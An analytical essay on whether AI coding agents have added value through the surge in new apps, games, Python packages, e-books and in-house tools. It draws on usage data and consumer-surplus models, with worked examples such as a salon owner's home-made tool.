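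The doubling of new apps is well established for Apple's App Store but doubtful for Google Play, where sources disagree. In April, new releases grew faster across the two stores combined than on the App Store alone, according to Appfigures, which is possible only if Google Play's releases more than doubled in a year. Demirer and colleagues found a much smaller recovery on Google Play, from about 42,000 new apps a month in January 2025 to about 60,000 by mid-2026, after a long decline from over 120,000 in 2020. They warn that their Google Play data are noisy because Google removes far more apps than the other stores do.

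AI is the most likely cause of the surge, though the evidence is mostly timing. Claude Code came out as a limited preview in February 2025 and more widely in May. MacStories, a site that reviews apps, reported in *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) that its writers received an unusual number of pitches from developers starting in autumn 2025. It attributes the rise to AI tools, which it says let experienced developers release and update apps faster and helped more newcomers release their first.

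Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago whom the Times interviewed, belongs partly to both groups because he could already program but had never made a mobile app. He spent seven weeks on InfoDrizzle, a news reader, which has had 1,300 downloads and made about $500. He then spent about a week on Stampa, which turns photos into digital postage stamps and has had 20,000 downloads, though both apps count equally in a total of new apps.

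### Downloads, spending and Apple's reply

Sensor Tower estimates that App Store downloads grew by 3% in 2025, to 35.4 billion, and by 2% in the first half of 2026, to 17.6 billion. TechSpot (2026) concludes from this that AI-made apps "are not finding many takers". That may be true, but these totals can't establish it, because they include downloads of all apps, old and new.

The totals are also so large that growth of 2% means about 345 million more downloads than in the first half of 2025. If all of these had gone to the additional new apps, of which there were about 280,000, each would have had about 1,200 downloads, nearly as many as InfoDrizzle. Most of the extra downloads probably went elsewhere. *State of Mobile 2026 report shows AI chatbot search and assistant growth* (2026), an account of Sensor Tower's review of 2025, describes surging downloads of AI apps, including chatbots from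 very large companies.

Download counts also leave out improvements to existing apps. If the salon company adds text-message reminders to its booking app, 2,000 salons receive them in an update and nobody downloads a new app. Most of the software people use in a given month is not new, so a good share of any benefit from AI coding would come through updates. Apple spokesperson Peter Ajemian told the Times that downloads are only one measure of the App Store's value, and these updates are the strongest reason to agree with him.

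Measures based on money are no better at showing what the new apps achieved. Snow (2026), in *App Store tops $1.4 trillion as AI apps fuel record developer earnings*, reports a 2025 total of $1.4 trillion, about twelve times the $114 billion that Appfigures estimates people spent on in-app purchases. Most of the total must therefore come from something else, presumably goods and services ordered through apps, such as taxi rides and groceries. A supermarket's sales through its app would count towards the total even if nobody released a new app all year.

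The latest figures are from November 2026. Apple's finance chief, Kevan Parekh, said on a call that the App Store's performance from July to September was "similar to the prior year", according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Apple says mobile gaming headwinds held App Store performance flat* (2026). He blamed weak mobile gaming, which he expects to continue until the end of the year, and pointed to changes in the store's business model in some countries. A Chinese account of the same call, 凤凰网's *苹果App Store面临监管与手游下滑双重压力，AI和第三方应用或成新增长点* (2026), adds that paid subscriptions reached a record and that subscription revenue from other companies' apps grew by more than 10%.

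Neither result is strong evidence about new apps. Courts have forced Apple to let apps send customers to outside payment systems, so Apple's income can fall even if people keep using the same apps. The growth in subscriptions may come largely from chatbots, since Sensor Tower says spending on AI apps pushed revenue from non-game apps above revenue from games in 2025. 9to5Mac's *Non-gaming apps drove mobile spending growth in Q2 as games fell 4.5%* (2026) reports that this shift continued into 2026.

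### Use in the first three months

Finding out whether people use the new apps requires separating them from the old ones. Demirer and colleagues did this for the App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store (add-ons for Google's browser) and SourceForge (an older site for desktop software).

They first grouped apps by the month in which each appeared. They left out apps from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, because phones and computers often come with those already installed. Then they measured how much use each app attracted in its first three months and added up the results for the month's whole group:

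Use of a month's new apps = sum, over all apps that first appeared that month, of each app's use in its first three months

If developers release twice as many apps and the extra ones do as well as the rest, this sum should double. A three-month window makes apps of different ages comparable and can still include recent releases. The researchers report similar results with other windows.

The stores publish different data, so "use" means something different for each. Apple doesn't publish downloads, so the researchers counted user ratings instead. Google gives installs only as a range, such as 1,000 to 5,000, and the researchers used the lower end. An app that grows from 1,100 installs to 4,900 therefore seems not to have grown. For Chrome, they used the highest user count each add-on had reached so far.

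Total use of new apps did not rise in any of the stores. It was about the same in 2025 as in 2024 on the App Store and Google Play, and it fell quickly on Chrome, where it had already been falling before agents arrived. SourceForge didn't even gain more new projects, which the researchers attribute to its developers using AI less.

They also calculated what share of each month's new apps had failed to find even a small audience after three months.

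| Store | Small audience means | Share of new apps, January 2025 | Share at the end of the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| App Store | fewer than 10 ratings | about 79% | about 86% |
| Chrome Web Store | fewer than 10 users | about 18% | about 31% |
| Google Play | 100 installs or fewer | | a smaller rise |

The App Store percentages are high partly because few users leave a rating. An app with 500 regular users might have three ratings, and InfoDrizzle, with 1,300 downloads, could well have fewer than ten. Chrome's figures come closer to measuring the share of apps that nobody uses, and they rose from under a fifth to nearly a third.

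A rising share of failures does not mean that fewer apps succeed. On the App Store, the share that reached ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%. If developers release 50% more apps, that leaves the number of successful ones unchanged:

1,000 apps × 21% = 210, and 1,500 apps × 14% = 210

Sensor Tower counted 84% more new apps in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If 14% of them reached ten ratings, compared with 21% the year before, the number of apps reaching that mark rose by about 23% (1.84 × 14 ÷ 21 ≈ 1.23). Demirer and colleagues argue that the rising share of failures rules out the possibility that new apps suit particular users better than older ones did. It doesn't, because more apps may be attracting small audiences even if most of the additional ones attract none.

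The total has a different weakness because a few hits can dominate it. Suppose one month's most popular new app collects 600,000 ratings and all the others together collect 400,000. A year later, there are twice as many ordinary apps and they collect 800,000 ratings, but the most popular new app gets only 200,000. The total is still a million, although people are using twice as much of the ordinary new software. Two years of data smooth out some of this monthly variation in hits, but a modest gain among small apps could still go unnoticed.

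Demirer and colleagues list further reasons for caution. Their data end in the spring of 2026, little more than a year after agents became common. People may need time to find new apps, and developers need time to improve them after the first complaints. Some of the new apps may also exist because AI created demand for them. For example, a wave of apps that put a new interface on a chatbot would raise the count even if writing code had not become any faster.

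### Games on Steam and Python packages

Steam has not had the surge in new games that Judge expected. The Slop's *A reviewer called this game AI slapped together* cites a count by the outlet AI and Games of 20,004 new games on Steam in 2025, or about 385 a week. PC Gamer's *Steam Week in Review* reports more than 300 in one week of June 2026, which shows no sign of a surge, though a single week is weak evidence.

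AI use in these games has grown much faster than the number of games. In 2025, 4,311 new games, or 22%, carried the notice that Steam requires for AI-generated material. In that June week, 120 games carried it, or nearly 40%. Techdirt's *AI Could Create A Massive Problem For Valve’s Steam* quotes a developer who estimated that about a third of the demos in a recent Steam festival had AI-generated art or other content.

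The notices that PC Gamer's writer examined mostly concern music, artwork and store images, so they give little information about how developers wrote the code. Besides code, a game needs fun rules, levels of the right difficulty and a consistent style, and making code easier to write provides none of these. This could explain why Steam has changed less than the App Store, where someone can turn a simple idea into a finished app in a week.

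In *So where are all the AI apps?* (Answer.AI, March 2026), Gallagher and Dimmendaal applied Judge's test to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, which programmers download and build into their own software. They found no obvious increase in the number of new packages since ChatGPT came out. The few spikes they saw came from spam and malicious software.

Anyone can upload a trivial package, so they also checked how often developers update packages that people use. They grouped the 15,000 most downloaded packages by the year each first appeared. The median package from 2014 had about 6 releases in its first year, compared with 13 for packages that appeared after ChatGPT's launch. But the median had already reached 10 by 2019, well before modern AI tools, and the increase may be due more to systems that publish updates automatically.

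Packages about AI were the exception. Among the more popular half of the 15,000, AI packages from recent years had a median of 21 to 26 releases in their first year, compared with about 10 for packages on other subjects. Gallagher and Dimmendaal offer two explanations: people who build AI tools are better at using them, and investors are paying for more work on AI software. They suspect money plays a part because skill alone should have sped up the less popular AI packages just as much.

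Gallagher and Dimmendaal's first finding was out of date within weeks. In an April note, they report that developers created more than 25,000 packages in March 2026, nearly double the figure for March 2025. Judge's data showed a similar delay. The tools are changing so quickly that a lack of new software in one month is poor evidence about the next. Gallagher and Dimmendaal say they are curious whether anyone will maintain the new packages, which a count of uploads can't show.

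### Worse apps or undiscovered apps

Flat use of new apps has two possible explanations. The first is that the extra apps are worse. When making an app took months, most people did so only if they expected it to find users. Now that it takes a week, people also publish ideas that would not have been worth months of work, and testing and polishing still take as long as before. The second is that the new apps are as good as the old ones, but users have limited attention, and search rankings and word of mouth can promote only so many apps at a time.

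Both explanations predict that total use stays flat while more apps fall below the threshold for a small audience. Suppose 100 new apps a month used to share 100,000 users, and developers now release 200. If the extra 100 are worthless, the other 100 keep all the users. If all 200 are equally good but users try no more apps than before, each gets half as many users.

Some evidence points to worse apps. The Slop describes a strategy in which a producer releases dozens of cheap games so that one in fifty pays for the rest. If each game costs $100, one modest success covers the $5,000 spent on fifty. At $10,000 a game, the producer would need a $500,000 hit. Very low costs therefore make it profitable to publish software that the producer expects to fail. PC Gamer's writer also noticed games that seemed neither designed nor priced for anyone to play.

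Apple, however, reviews every app before it appears in the App Store and rejects some of the worst. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* counts 9,100,620 submissions in 2025 and 2,093,244 rejections. According to SecurityWeek (2026), more than 1.2 million of the rejections were new apps and about 800,000 were updates. Apple (2026) says it identified more than 371,000 submissions as spam, copycats or misleading. Developers can correct a rejected app and resubmit it, so the figures don't show how many apps never appeared, but they suggest that the apps that reach users are better than those submitted.

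The best evidence against the first explanation is a reviewer's impression. In April 2026, MacStories reported that the mix of quality among the apps developers sent it "hasn't suffered meaningfully" despite the surge in new apps. Its writers see many new apps and had expected a decline. But developers who write to a review site are probably more serious than those who don't, and MacStories admits that it may not see the worst of the new apps.

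A later MacStories article, *App Store Chaos*, is somewhat more negative. It describes many of the new apps as mediocre, though it still finds some of them exciting and welcomes people who would never have made an app before. It also says that finding good apps has gone "from bad to worse" and that selling on the App Store has become harder for everyone.

These observations suggest that both explanations are partly right and that the two problems make each other worse. Bad apps can make good ones harder to find, since someone who searches for a habit tracker and finds forty poor ones may give up before reaching the good one. Phillip Shoemaker, who ran the App Store until 2016, told the Times that the store has no shelf space to fill up, so apps that "somebody might use once" aren't necessarily a problem for Apple. They can still be a problem for users, who have to look through them in search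 results.

Data on what people do after installing an app would help show whether the extra apps are worse or just hard to find. If they are worse, the few people who try them should delete them sooner than people deleted earlier apps. If they are just hard to find, those who try them should keep them as often as people kept earlier apps. Demirer and colleagues' data don't follow individual users, and average star ratings are little help because 86% of new App Store apps have fewer than ten ratings.

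New apps may not increase total use even when they are good and people find them. According to Sensor Tower's review of 2025, the average person uses 34 apps a month and spends 3.6 hours a day on them, and there is a limit to how much time people will spend on their phones. Someone who replaces an irritating habit tracker with a better one adds a download but no extra time. Users could therefore benefit somewhat even if total use stays flat, though flat use makes a large benefit from new apps less likely.

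## What additional software is worth to users

The apps that developers have added since 2025 have probably made app stores slightly more valuable to users, but by much less than the doubling in their number suggests. Total use of new apps has stayed flat, which rules out a gain in proportion to the number of apps but not a gain of a few percent. In books, the closest comparison, the number of new e-books on Amazon tripled after language models arrived, and AI-written titles made the new books of 2025 about 7% more valuable to readers.

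### How economists turn use into value

Download counts show how many people tried an app, but not how much it benefited them. Economists estimate the benefit by treating each download as a choice. Someone who wants to track habits can download an existing app, download a new one, or do without. People who choose a new app presumably expect it to serve them better than the alternatives, so the share of people who choose new apps is evidence of how good those apps are.

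The simplest model of such choices is the logit model. Each app has an average appeal, written δ, and the model adds a random amount for each person's own taste. Doing without has an average appeal of zero. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, use this model to express what a whole set of options is worth to one person. Converted into money, their expression is:

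Value per choice = (1/α) × ln(1 + Σe^δ)

The sum is over all available apps, and the 1 represents the option of choosing none of them. α is how much an app's appeal falls when its price rises by one dollar, so 1/α is the dollar value of one unit of appeal.

Now suppose developers release some new apps. Write A for the bracket before they do so (1 plus the sum over existing apps) and B for the sum over the new ones. In the logit model, the new apps receive a share s = B ÷ (A + B) of all choices, which gives:

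Gain per choice = (1/α)·ln(A + B) − (1/α)·ln(A) = −(1/α)·ln(1 − s)

If new apps take 2% of choices and 1/α is $5, the average gain per choice is −5 × ln(0.98), or about 10 cents, including the 98% of choices that go to something else. With 50 million such choices a month, users would gain about $5 million a month.

The formula doesn't include the number of new apps. Two people in a hundred pick a new app, and they are better off by about $5 on average than with their next-best option, so the gain is 10 cents whether 100 apps make up the 2% or 100,000 do. If 100,000 apps attract no more people in total than 100 would have, each must be far less appealing. Doubling the number of new apps therefore benefits users only as far as it raises s. If s doubled too, to 4%, the gain would rise to about 20 cents.

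### What the formula leaves out

Copies are one problem. Suppose a new app is identical to an existing habit tracker and takes half of its users. Nobody is better off, but the formula gives a positive gain, because the logit model assumes that people's tastes for any two apps are unrelated. A common correction is the nested logit model, which adds a number σ between 0 and 1 for how closely the products in a market resemble each other. When a market accounts for a small part of all choices and new products take a share w of the use within it, the value of that market to users grows by a factor of roughly:

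(1 − w)^−(1−σ)

Suppose new apps take 10% of app use. The resulting gain in the market's value depends on σ, which measures how closely the new apps substitute for the old. The market becomes 11% more valuable when σ is 0, about 5% more valuable when σ is 0.5, and no more valuable when σ is 1, because the new apps are then perfect substitutes for the old.

Both models also assume that people know every option and can compare them all without effort, so an extra app can never make anyone worse off. Real users have to search, and they often choose badly. *Information and the Welfare Benefits from Differentiated Products* (Reimers, Riedl and Waldfogel, 2025) studies this with data on which video games people owned, how long they played them and which purchases they regretted. It estimates that if players had known in advance which games they would enjoy, they would have spent half as much, and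 their consumer surplus would have risen by more than everything they currently spend on games. Players who followed good personalised predictions would get about 40% of that benefit. Helping people find the right product among those that already exist may therefore be worth more than adding new ones. Because users often choose badly, a download is also weaker evidence of value than the logit model assumes.

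Free apps create a different difficulty, because economists need prices to estimate α. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, had no prices for individual songs, so they assumed that sellers had set the average price to maximise profit and worked out α from that. This method doesn't work for free apps. Researchers can still estimate the percentage by which new apps raise consumer surplus, because α cancels out, but to estimate the gain in dollars they need another method, such as asking people what they would pay.

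The formula doesn't account for harm. A choice reflects what someone expected when they installed an app, so a data leak six months later doesn't change the result. The formula also leaves out the people in the leaked address books, who never chose the app.

### Hits, small audiences and better matches

Demirer and colleagues consider three ways more new apps could benefit users and argue that their data rule out all three.

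Total use of new apps was flat or falling in every store studied. It would have risen if the extra apps had included a few hits that very many people use.

The extra apps could also each find a small audience, and together these audiences could account for a lot of use. Economists call this the long tail. Aguiar and Waldfogel cite an estimate that being able to find obscure titles online was worth as much as $1.03 billion to book buyers in 2000. But if this were happening in the app stores, total use would have risen with the number of apps, and it did not.

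The last possibility is that new apps could suit users' needs better. A runner who switches from a general fitness app to one for trail running benefits even if total use stays the same. Demirer and colleagues argue that such apps would attract at least a modest audience, whereas a growing share of new apps fail to reach one. They conclude that the gain from better matches is "also ruled out".

### Testing the case against better matches

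That conclusion doesn't follow, because the number of apps that find an audience can rise while their share falls. The monthly figures for the App Store suggest that it did, counting apps that reached ten ratings within three months:

| App Store | New apps a month | Share with ten ratings | Apps with ten ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | about 40,000 | 21% | 8,400 |
| January–March 2026 | about 79,000 | 14% | about 11,000 |
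| April 2026 | about 100,000 | 14% | 14,000 |

Even if 50,000 apps were released in January 2025, the top of Demirer and colleagues' range for that period, 10,500 would have reached ten ratings, still fewer than the later figures. The January to March figure comes from Sensor Tower's count. The last row is less certain because the data end in May 2026, before the apps released in April had been out for three months, so their share could turn out lower than 14%.

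The Chrome store probably followed the same pattern. Developers added about 5,000 add-ons a month in 2023 and about 13,000 a month by mid-2026. In the latest data, 69% of new add-ons reached ten users. At that rate, about 9,000 of the 13,000 added each month would reach ten users. In January 2025, when the share was 82%, developers would have needed to release almost 11,000 add-ons for 9,000 to reach ten users.

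More new apps are therefore finding an audience, as one would expect if some people were getting better matches. The flat totals still limit how large that gain can be. Demirer and colleagues count only new apps in their total use, so it would have risen if many runners had left an old fitness app for a new trail-running app, and it didn't. People who would have tried some new app anyway may still have gained by finding one that suits them better. In the logit model, even this gain would raise s, because a better set of new apps would draw more people away from the old ones. With s unchanged, the formula gives a gain of zero from the extra apps.

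The same reasoning applies to apps with small audiences, but the logit model assumes that everyone who picks a new app gains about the same amount on average ($5 in the example), and this may be wrong. In the model, an app that helps twelve people manage a rare illness is worth no more than a game that twelve people open once. If the extra apps include more of the first kind, their value could rise even if their total use doesn't. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that ratings and downloads don't necessarily track the value users get, particularly from free apps.

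Their case against hits is the strongest of the three, because an app that millions of people adopted within three months would show up in the totals. But a program that spreads slowly over several years would not be visible there yet.

### Why more attempts help when success is hard to predict

A large number of new apps is likely to include some hits, even if most are poor. Aguiar and Waldfogel explain why in their study of recorded music. The number of new music releases in the United States tripled between 2000 and 2008, as digital tools made recording and distributing a song much cheaper. How much listeners gained depends on whether record labels can tell in advance which songs will succeed.

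Suppose 30 app ideas exist. Three would attract 10,000 users each, and the other 27 would attract 100 each. When apps are expensive to make, developers build only ten of the 30, and when costs fall they build the rest. If developers know which ideas are good, all three hits are among the first ten. The other 20 apps then bring in 2,000 users in total. If developers have no idea which are good, the first ten include one hit on average. The next 20 include the other two, and bring in 21,800 users:

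2 × 10,000 + 18 × 100 = 21,800

In Aguiar and Waldfogel's model, an investor estimates a product's revenue with some error and releases the product if the estimate exceeds its cost. They fitted a nested logit model to 2011 digital song sales in 17 countries and used it to calculate what US listeners would have lost with only a third as many new songs. One version kept the third that turned out to be most popular, as if labels had perfect foresight. The other kept the third that looked most promising before release, based on facts such as the artist's earlier sales and the record label. Listeners gained nearly 20 times as much from the additional songs in the second version as in the first. After subtracting production costs, the total benefit was still more than ten times as large.

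The multiple of 20 hardly changed under different assumptions about demand, but it depended heavily on how well labels can predict success. It also requires that listeners find the good songs. The growing share of best-sellers from new artists and small independent labels is evidence that they did.

The example of music gives some support to the optimistic view of AI-made apps, since app developers often can't predict success either. But the argument only works if the additional apps have a real chance of succeeding by luck, even when their makers expect little. In music, technology made recording and distribution cheaper without changing who could write a good song. Coding agents make it easier to release an app with no testing and no plan to improve it, which could make its failure predictable. Use of new apps has stayed flat, which suggests that the additional apps released in 2025 included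 few hits, though a year is a short time for hits to emerge.

### Apps lost after the EU's privacy law

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied the opposite case, in which developers released fewer apps. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018, raising developers' costs, such as legal fees, and limiting their use of personal data for advertising. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

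Janßen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps on Google Play from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, and the rate of new releases then fell by 47.2%. They used a nested logit model to estimate how much users value apps, and combined it with a model of developers who can't fully predict which apps will succeed. They concluded that, in the long run, the law reduces consumer surplus by 32% and total app use by 30.6%.

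If the same relationship held in the other direction, 89% more new apps would eventually bring 47% more consumer surplus (1 ÷ 0.528 ≈ 1.89, and 1 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 1.47). The number of new apps on the App Store has risen by about that much, so the gain for users would be large.

The evidence doesn't support applying the figure to AI-assisted software. After the privacy law, the number of apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year of release fell nearly as much as the total number of releases, so the apps that developers never made would have succeeded about as often as the rest. The apps added since 2025 succeed much less often and have not raised total use. The privacy law made apps costlier and less profitable for careful and careless developers alike, whereas cheaper coding has the most effect on ideas that nobody had thought worth the work.

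The studies also differ in their audiences and time periods. Janßen and colleagues allowed a year for apps to become popular, while Demirer and colleagues allowed three months. Janßen and colleagues also found that the average app had more users after the law, which they attribute to higher development costs, since a costlier app needs more users to pay for itself. By the same logic, falling costs should reduce this average even if the extra apps are useful, so a lower average is not in itself a bad sign.

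Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that an early version of the privacy study had no control group and lacked an important variable, and they believe it probably overstates the number of apps that the law drove out. Janßen and colleagues concede that untreated apps are hard to find, because the law applies to any company that handles EU residents' data, wherever it is based. The Oxford criticism most directly concerns withdrawn apps, while the 32% estimate rests on the fall in new releases. But without a control group, other changes at Google Play could explain part of that fall too. According to Waldfogel's web page, *Recent publications*, a major revision is on the way, so the figures may change. They also cover only what users lost in choice, since Janßen and colleagues did not estimate what the privacy protections were worth.

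### Books since language models

Reimers and Waldfogel's study of books is a better guide, because it covers a surge in products that AI made easier to produce. New e-books on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to over 300,000 a month in late 2025. The researchers took a random sample of more than 330,000 titles released since 2020 and used each book's number of ratings as a measure of how many people had read it. Older books have had longer to collect ratings, so the researchers adjusted every count to the number expected six years after release.

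Reimers and Waldfogel then ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 of the books through a program that detects AI-written text. Most books with AI text attracted few readers. Books with AI text averaged 6 ratings, compared with 82 for the others, and their star ratings were lower. Among books in the same category and month, those with AI text had about 61% fewer ratings.

One study estimated the value of AI books by calculating consumer surplus with a nested logit model, first for all of a year's new books and then without those containing AI text. Its main value for the substitution parameter σ was 0.443.

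| Year of release | AI share of new books reached | Gain in consumer surplus from AI books | AI books' share of readers (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 30% | 0.44% | 0.8% |
| 2024 | 45% | 3.26% | 5.6% |
| 2025 | over 60% | 7.23% | 11.8% |

The last column comes from the nested logit formula given earlier. For 2025, (1 − 0.118)^−0.557 is about 1.072, which matches the 7.23% gain. AI books made up more than half of that year's releases but attracted only about an eighth of the readers. The estimated gain for 2025 depends on how similar books are (σ), ranging from 3.2% with σ at 0.75 to 9.8% with σ at 0.25.

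These percentages compare each year's new books with and without AI. Readers can also choose from everything published earlier, so the gain as a share of all reading is smaller. The gain also came from the middle of the market, since the 200 most popular new books in each category did not get better as releases increased.

In the first version of their study, from January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel calculated that AI could eventually raise consumer surplus from books by a quarter to a half. In the newest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), they call the gain modest. The first version had no direct information about which books contained AI text. The two estimates also describe different things, because the earlier one assumed that the faster pace of releases would last long enough to become normal.

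Authors who were already writing before language models have released more books since then, so Reimers and Waldfogel see no sign that AI drove them out. Other research suggests that some of them lost income. Krass's summary for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a study in which AI books took revenue and top sales ranks from other books through their volume. Both findings could be correct, because an author can publish more and earn less. Among the 50 best-sellers, books with substantial AI text drew 45% of their text from passages with rare expressions found in existing books. A 7% gain in reader surplus excludes authors' lost income and any harm from copying, so it doesn't measure the overall gain.

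### How far the result for books applies to apps

Demirer and colleagues contrast apps with books, a market in which small audiences did add up. The contrast may be weaker than it looks. If AI books had an eighth of the readers of 2025's new titles, and the other books kept their readers, total use rose by about 13% (1 ÷ 0.882). An increase of that size might not stand out in two years of monthly app data, which a single popular release can shift. Flat use of new apps is therefore good evidence against a gain of 50% or 100%, but poor evidence against one of 7%.

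It may also be too early to judge what the additional software is worth to users. By the end of 2023, nearly a third of new books contained AI text, but they accounted for less than 1% of readers. Their share of readers was much larger two years later. Reimers and Waldfogel found that an author's books written with AI were less popular than the same author's books written without it, but that the gap narrowed each year. They attribute the narrowing to better models, not to authors' experience with them. Coding agents became common only in 2025, so the available app data may cover only the first stage of the same process.

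More than half of the difference in popularity between AI books and other books came from who wrote them. First-time authors and authors whose earlier books had sold poorly were the most likely to use AI. If the same is true of apps, better tools would close only part of the gap, because a newcomer with a good coding agent still has to know what users need.

Apps probably substitute for each other more closely than books do. A keen reader finishes one thriller and buys another, but someone with a good calendar app has little use for a second. That would put σ for apps nearer the upper end of the range, where the gain for books in 2025 was 3.2%. However, a count of ratings gives equal weight to a book that provides a few evenings of pleasure and a small program that can save its user ten minutes a day for years. Unlike a book, software also needs repairs after release, and users lose the benefit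 if an abandoned app stops working.

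## Software used inside firms and software people make for themselves

App stores and public code leave out the tools that people make for their own use and the programs that companies write for their staff. Some of the largest gains from AI coding could come from this software, because the person who makes such a tool often knows exactly what it should do. But few people have measured those gains. Most available figures count projects started or record what employees and executives believe. The share of companies that see any effect on profit did not change between 2025 and 2026.

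### Why home-made tools reduce downloads

Suppose a salon owner pays £60 a year for an app that tracks stocks of hair dye, and the app is worth £150 a year to the salon. The owner then spends six hours describing a replacement to a vibe coding tool. The replacement also records which mixture each regular customer has, so it is worth £240 a year. It costs £30 a year to run, and the owner's six hours cost £90 at £15 an hour.

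| Per year | Store app | Own tool, first year | Own tool, later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to the salon | £150 | £240 | £240 |
| Subscription | £60 | £0 | £0 |
| Running costs | £0 | £30 | £30 |
| Building time | £0 | £90 | £0 |
| **Salon's surplus** | **£90** | **£120** | **£210** |
| App maker's profit | £60 | £0 | £0 |
| **Total benefit** | **£150** | **£120** | **£210** |

The salon is better off from the first year, but the app's maker has lost a subscriber and nobody has downloaded anything new. If many people did the same, downloads and spending on apps would fall while users gained. Flat downloads are therefore not evidence for or against this kind of benefit.

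The total benefit rises by less than the salon gains because the £60 the salon stops paying was the app maker's profit, assuming that serving one more salon cost the app maker almost nothing. Over two years, the salon gains £150 by switching, but the total benefit rises by only £30. The total gain is much larger when no suitable product existed, as with Ford's friend at the immigration nonprofit, because no seller loses a customer.

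The result also depends on how long the owner keeps using the tool. It is worth £120 a year more than the app, so it takes nine months to make up for the cost of building it. If the tool breaks after three months and the owner goes back to the app, the salon is £60 worse off than if it had never switched.

### How much people build and how long they keep it

People start more than a million projects a week on Lovable and have started 50 million in all, according to Webhosting.today's *Lovable, Bolt and Replit are generating millions of projects every week* (2026). Developers released about 21,500 new apps a week on the App Store in the first half of 2026. Even if all of those apps were made with Lovable, about 98% of Lovable's projects would not be on the App Store. But the project counts come from Lovable itself, and a project can be anything from a finished tool to a first attempt abandoned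 after ten minutes.

Lovable also has yearly revenue of more than $400 million from 8 million registered users, or about $50 each. Revenue is better evidence of value than the number of projects, because people rarely keep paying for something useless. However, many users may be paying in the hope of selling what they make. Redwerk's *Vibe Coding Report 2026* (2026) cites Lovable's own breakdown of its users, in which 45.7% call themselves founders or co-founders and only 5.8% are engineers. Founders usually build for customers, so a large share of the 50 million projects are probably attempts at a product rather than tools for their makers' own use.

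Questera's *State of Vibe Coding 2026* (2026) reports that about 39% of all projects on another platform, Greta.sh, reached a live public web address. The share was about 34% for projects started between February and August 2026, which have had less time to reach one. A project with a live address may still have no visitors. Task lists, project trackers and similar tools made up about 21% of the apps that Questera sampled. Many free programs already do these jobs, so a home-made one adds value only to the extent that it suits its maker better.

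Data on what happens months later are scarce. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) reports that Evangelos Paterakis, a Linux app developer, checked 120 projects that Flathub, a store for Linux apps, had rejected for heavy use of AI. He found that 88 of them (73%) were no longer under active development, though most were only months old, and that many of the makers had deleted the code.

This is weak evidence about tools for personal use. The makers wanted to publish their apps and may have stopped working on them because Flathub rejected them. Paterakis also had no comparison with hand-written hobby projects, many of which are abandoned too. A small tool that already does its job may need no further development, so some makers may still use theirs. Lovable and its competitors could provide much better evidence by publishing how many projects anyone still opens six months after they were started.

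### Work that would not otherwise have been done

Employees also build tools for themselves and their colleagues. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it. Since they used Claude in about 59% of their work, these additional tasks made up roughly 16% of everything they did. Their examples included scaling up projects, making nice-to-have interactive dashboards, writing documentation and tests that nobody wanted to write, and running experiments that would not have been worth doing by hand. They also fixed "papercuts", small annoyances such as badly structured code. These fixes made up 8.6% of tasks in Anthropic's records of how its staff used Claude Code.

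The 27% is imprecise because the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, offered only five answers, from "0–20%" to "80–100%". If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of these ranges, the exact percentages could average anything from 17% to 37%. The form asked for respondents' names, and they worked for the company that sells Claude. About half of them had answered a post in an internal channel, which probably attracted keen users. Anthropic acknowledges these problems. Its staff were also using models that are now more than a year old, so the share may well have changed.

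O'Reilly's two writers, who think coding was never the obstacle, accept the 27% but doubt that all of it was worth doing. Their doubt is reasonable because "would not have been done" can describe an unmet need or a low priority. If people do a task only when it is worth more than it costs them, the value of the additional tasks lies between two limits:

Cost with AI < value of the task < cost by hand

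A developer at the salon company might build a dashboard that shows which reminders failed to arrive. At £50 an hour for the developer's time, it would cost £500 to build by hand and £50 with an agent. If the dashboard is worth £450 to the company, it meets a real need that was slightly too expensive to meet by hand, and the company gains £400. If it is worth £60, the company gains only £10, which is lost once a colleague spends half an hour reviewing the code. Both dashboards would count equally towards the 27%.

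If the values of these additional tasks are spread evenly between the £50 they cost with AI and the £500 they would have cost by hand, the average gain is half of the cost saving, or £225. Economists use the same rule for trips that people make only because a new road is faster. Valuing each additional task at the full £500 would double the estimated gain to £450.

The limits don't always hold. An organisation without a budget may leave a need worth £5,000 unmet because it can't find even £500, and the gain from meeting that need is far larger than the formula allows. An employee may also do a task that isn't worth its full cost, because other people pay for the review, the maintenance and the AI. Anthropic could afford to do most things it considered important, so its additional work is more likely to have been low priority than a nonprofit's.

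Some of the additional work was outside people's expertise. One Anthropic engineer who normally works on the parts of a system that customers never see used Claude to build a complex user interface that surprised the company's designers. The O'Reilly article describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 workers in which AI helped everyone come up with ideas equally well, but those furthest from their own field did 13% worse than experts when carrying the ideas out. This may matter less for a tool that only its maker uses, since the maker will notice a missing button, though they may not notice a wrong total.

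### Companies that build instead of buying

For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Of these, 32% said their company had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the equivalent with coding agents. The share was 41% in technology companies and 17% in the public and social sector.

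As with the salon owner's decision, a software seller loses revenue, and the replacement appears in no store and usually in no public project. However, a company counts towards the 32% whether it gave up a small add-on or an entire payroll system. The question was about the decision not to buy, so the answers don't show whether the replacement worked or what it cost to maintain.

If in-house software and other uses of AI were making companies much more efficient, one might expect higher profits. In the same survey, 37% attributed at least some gain in operating profit to AI, about the same share as in 2025, even though the share of companies using AI widely rose from 38% to 44% over that year. But 80% of individual workers said AI had made them more productive. The profit question covers every use of AI, from chatbots to factory planning, so it can't isolate the effect of coding tools.

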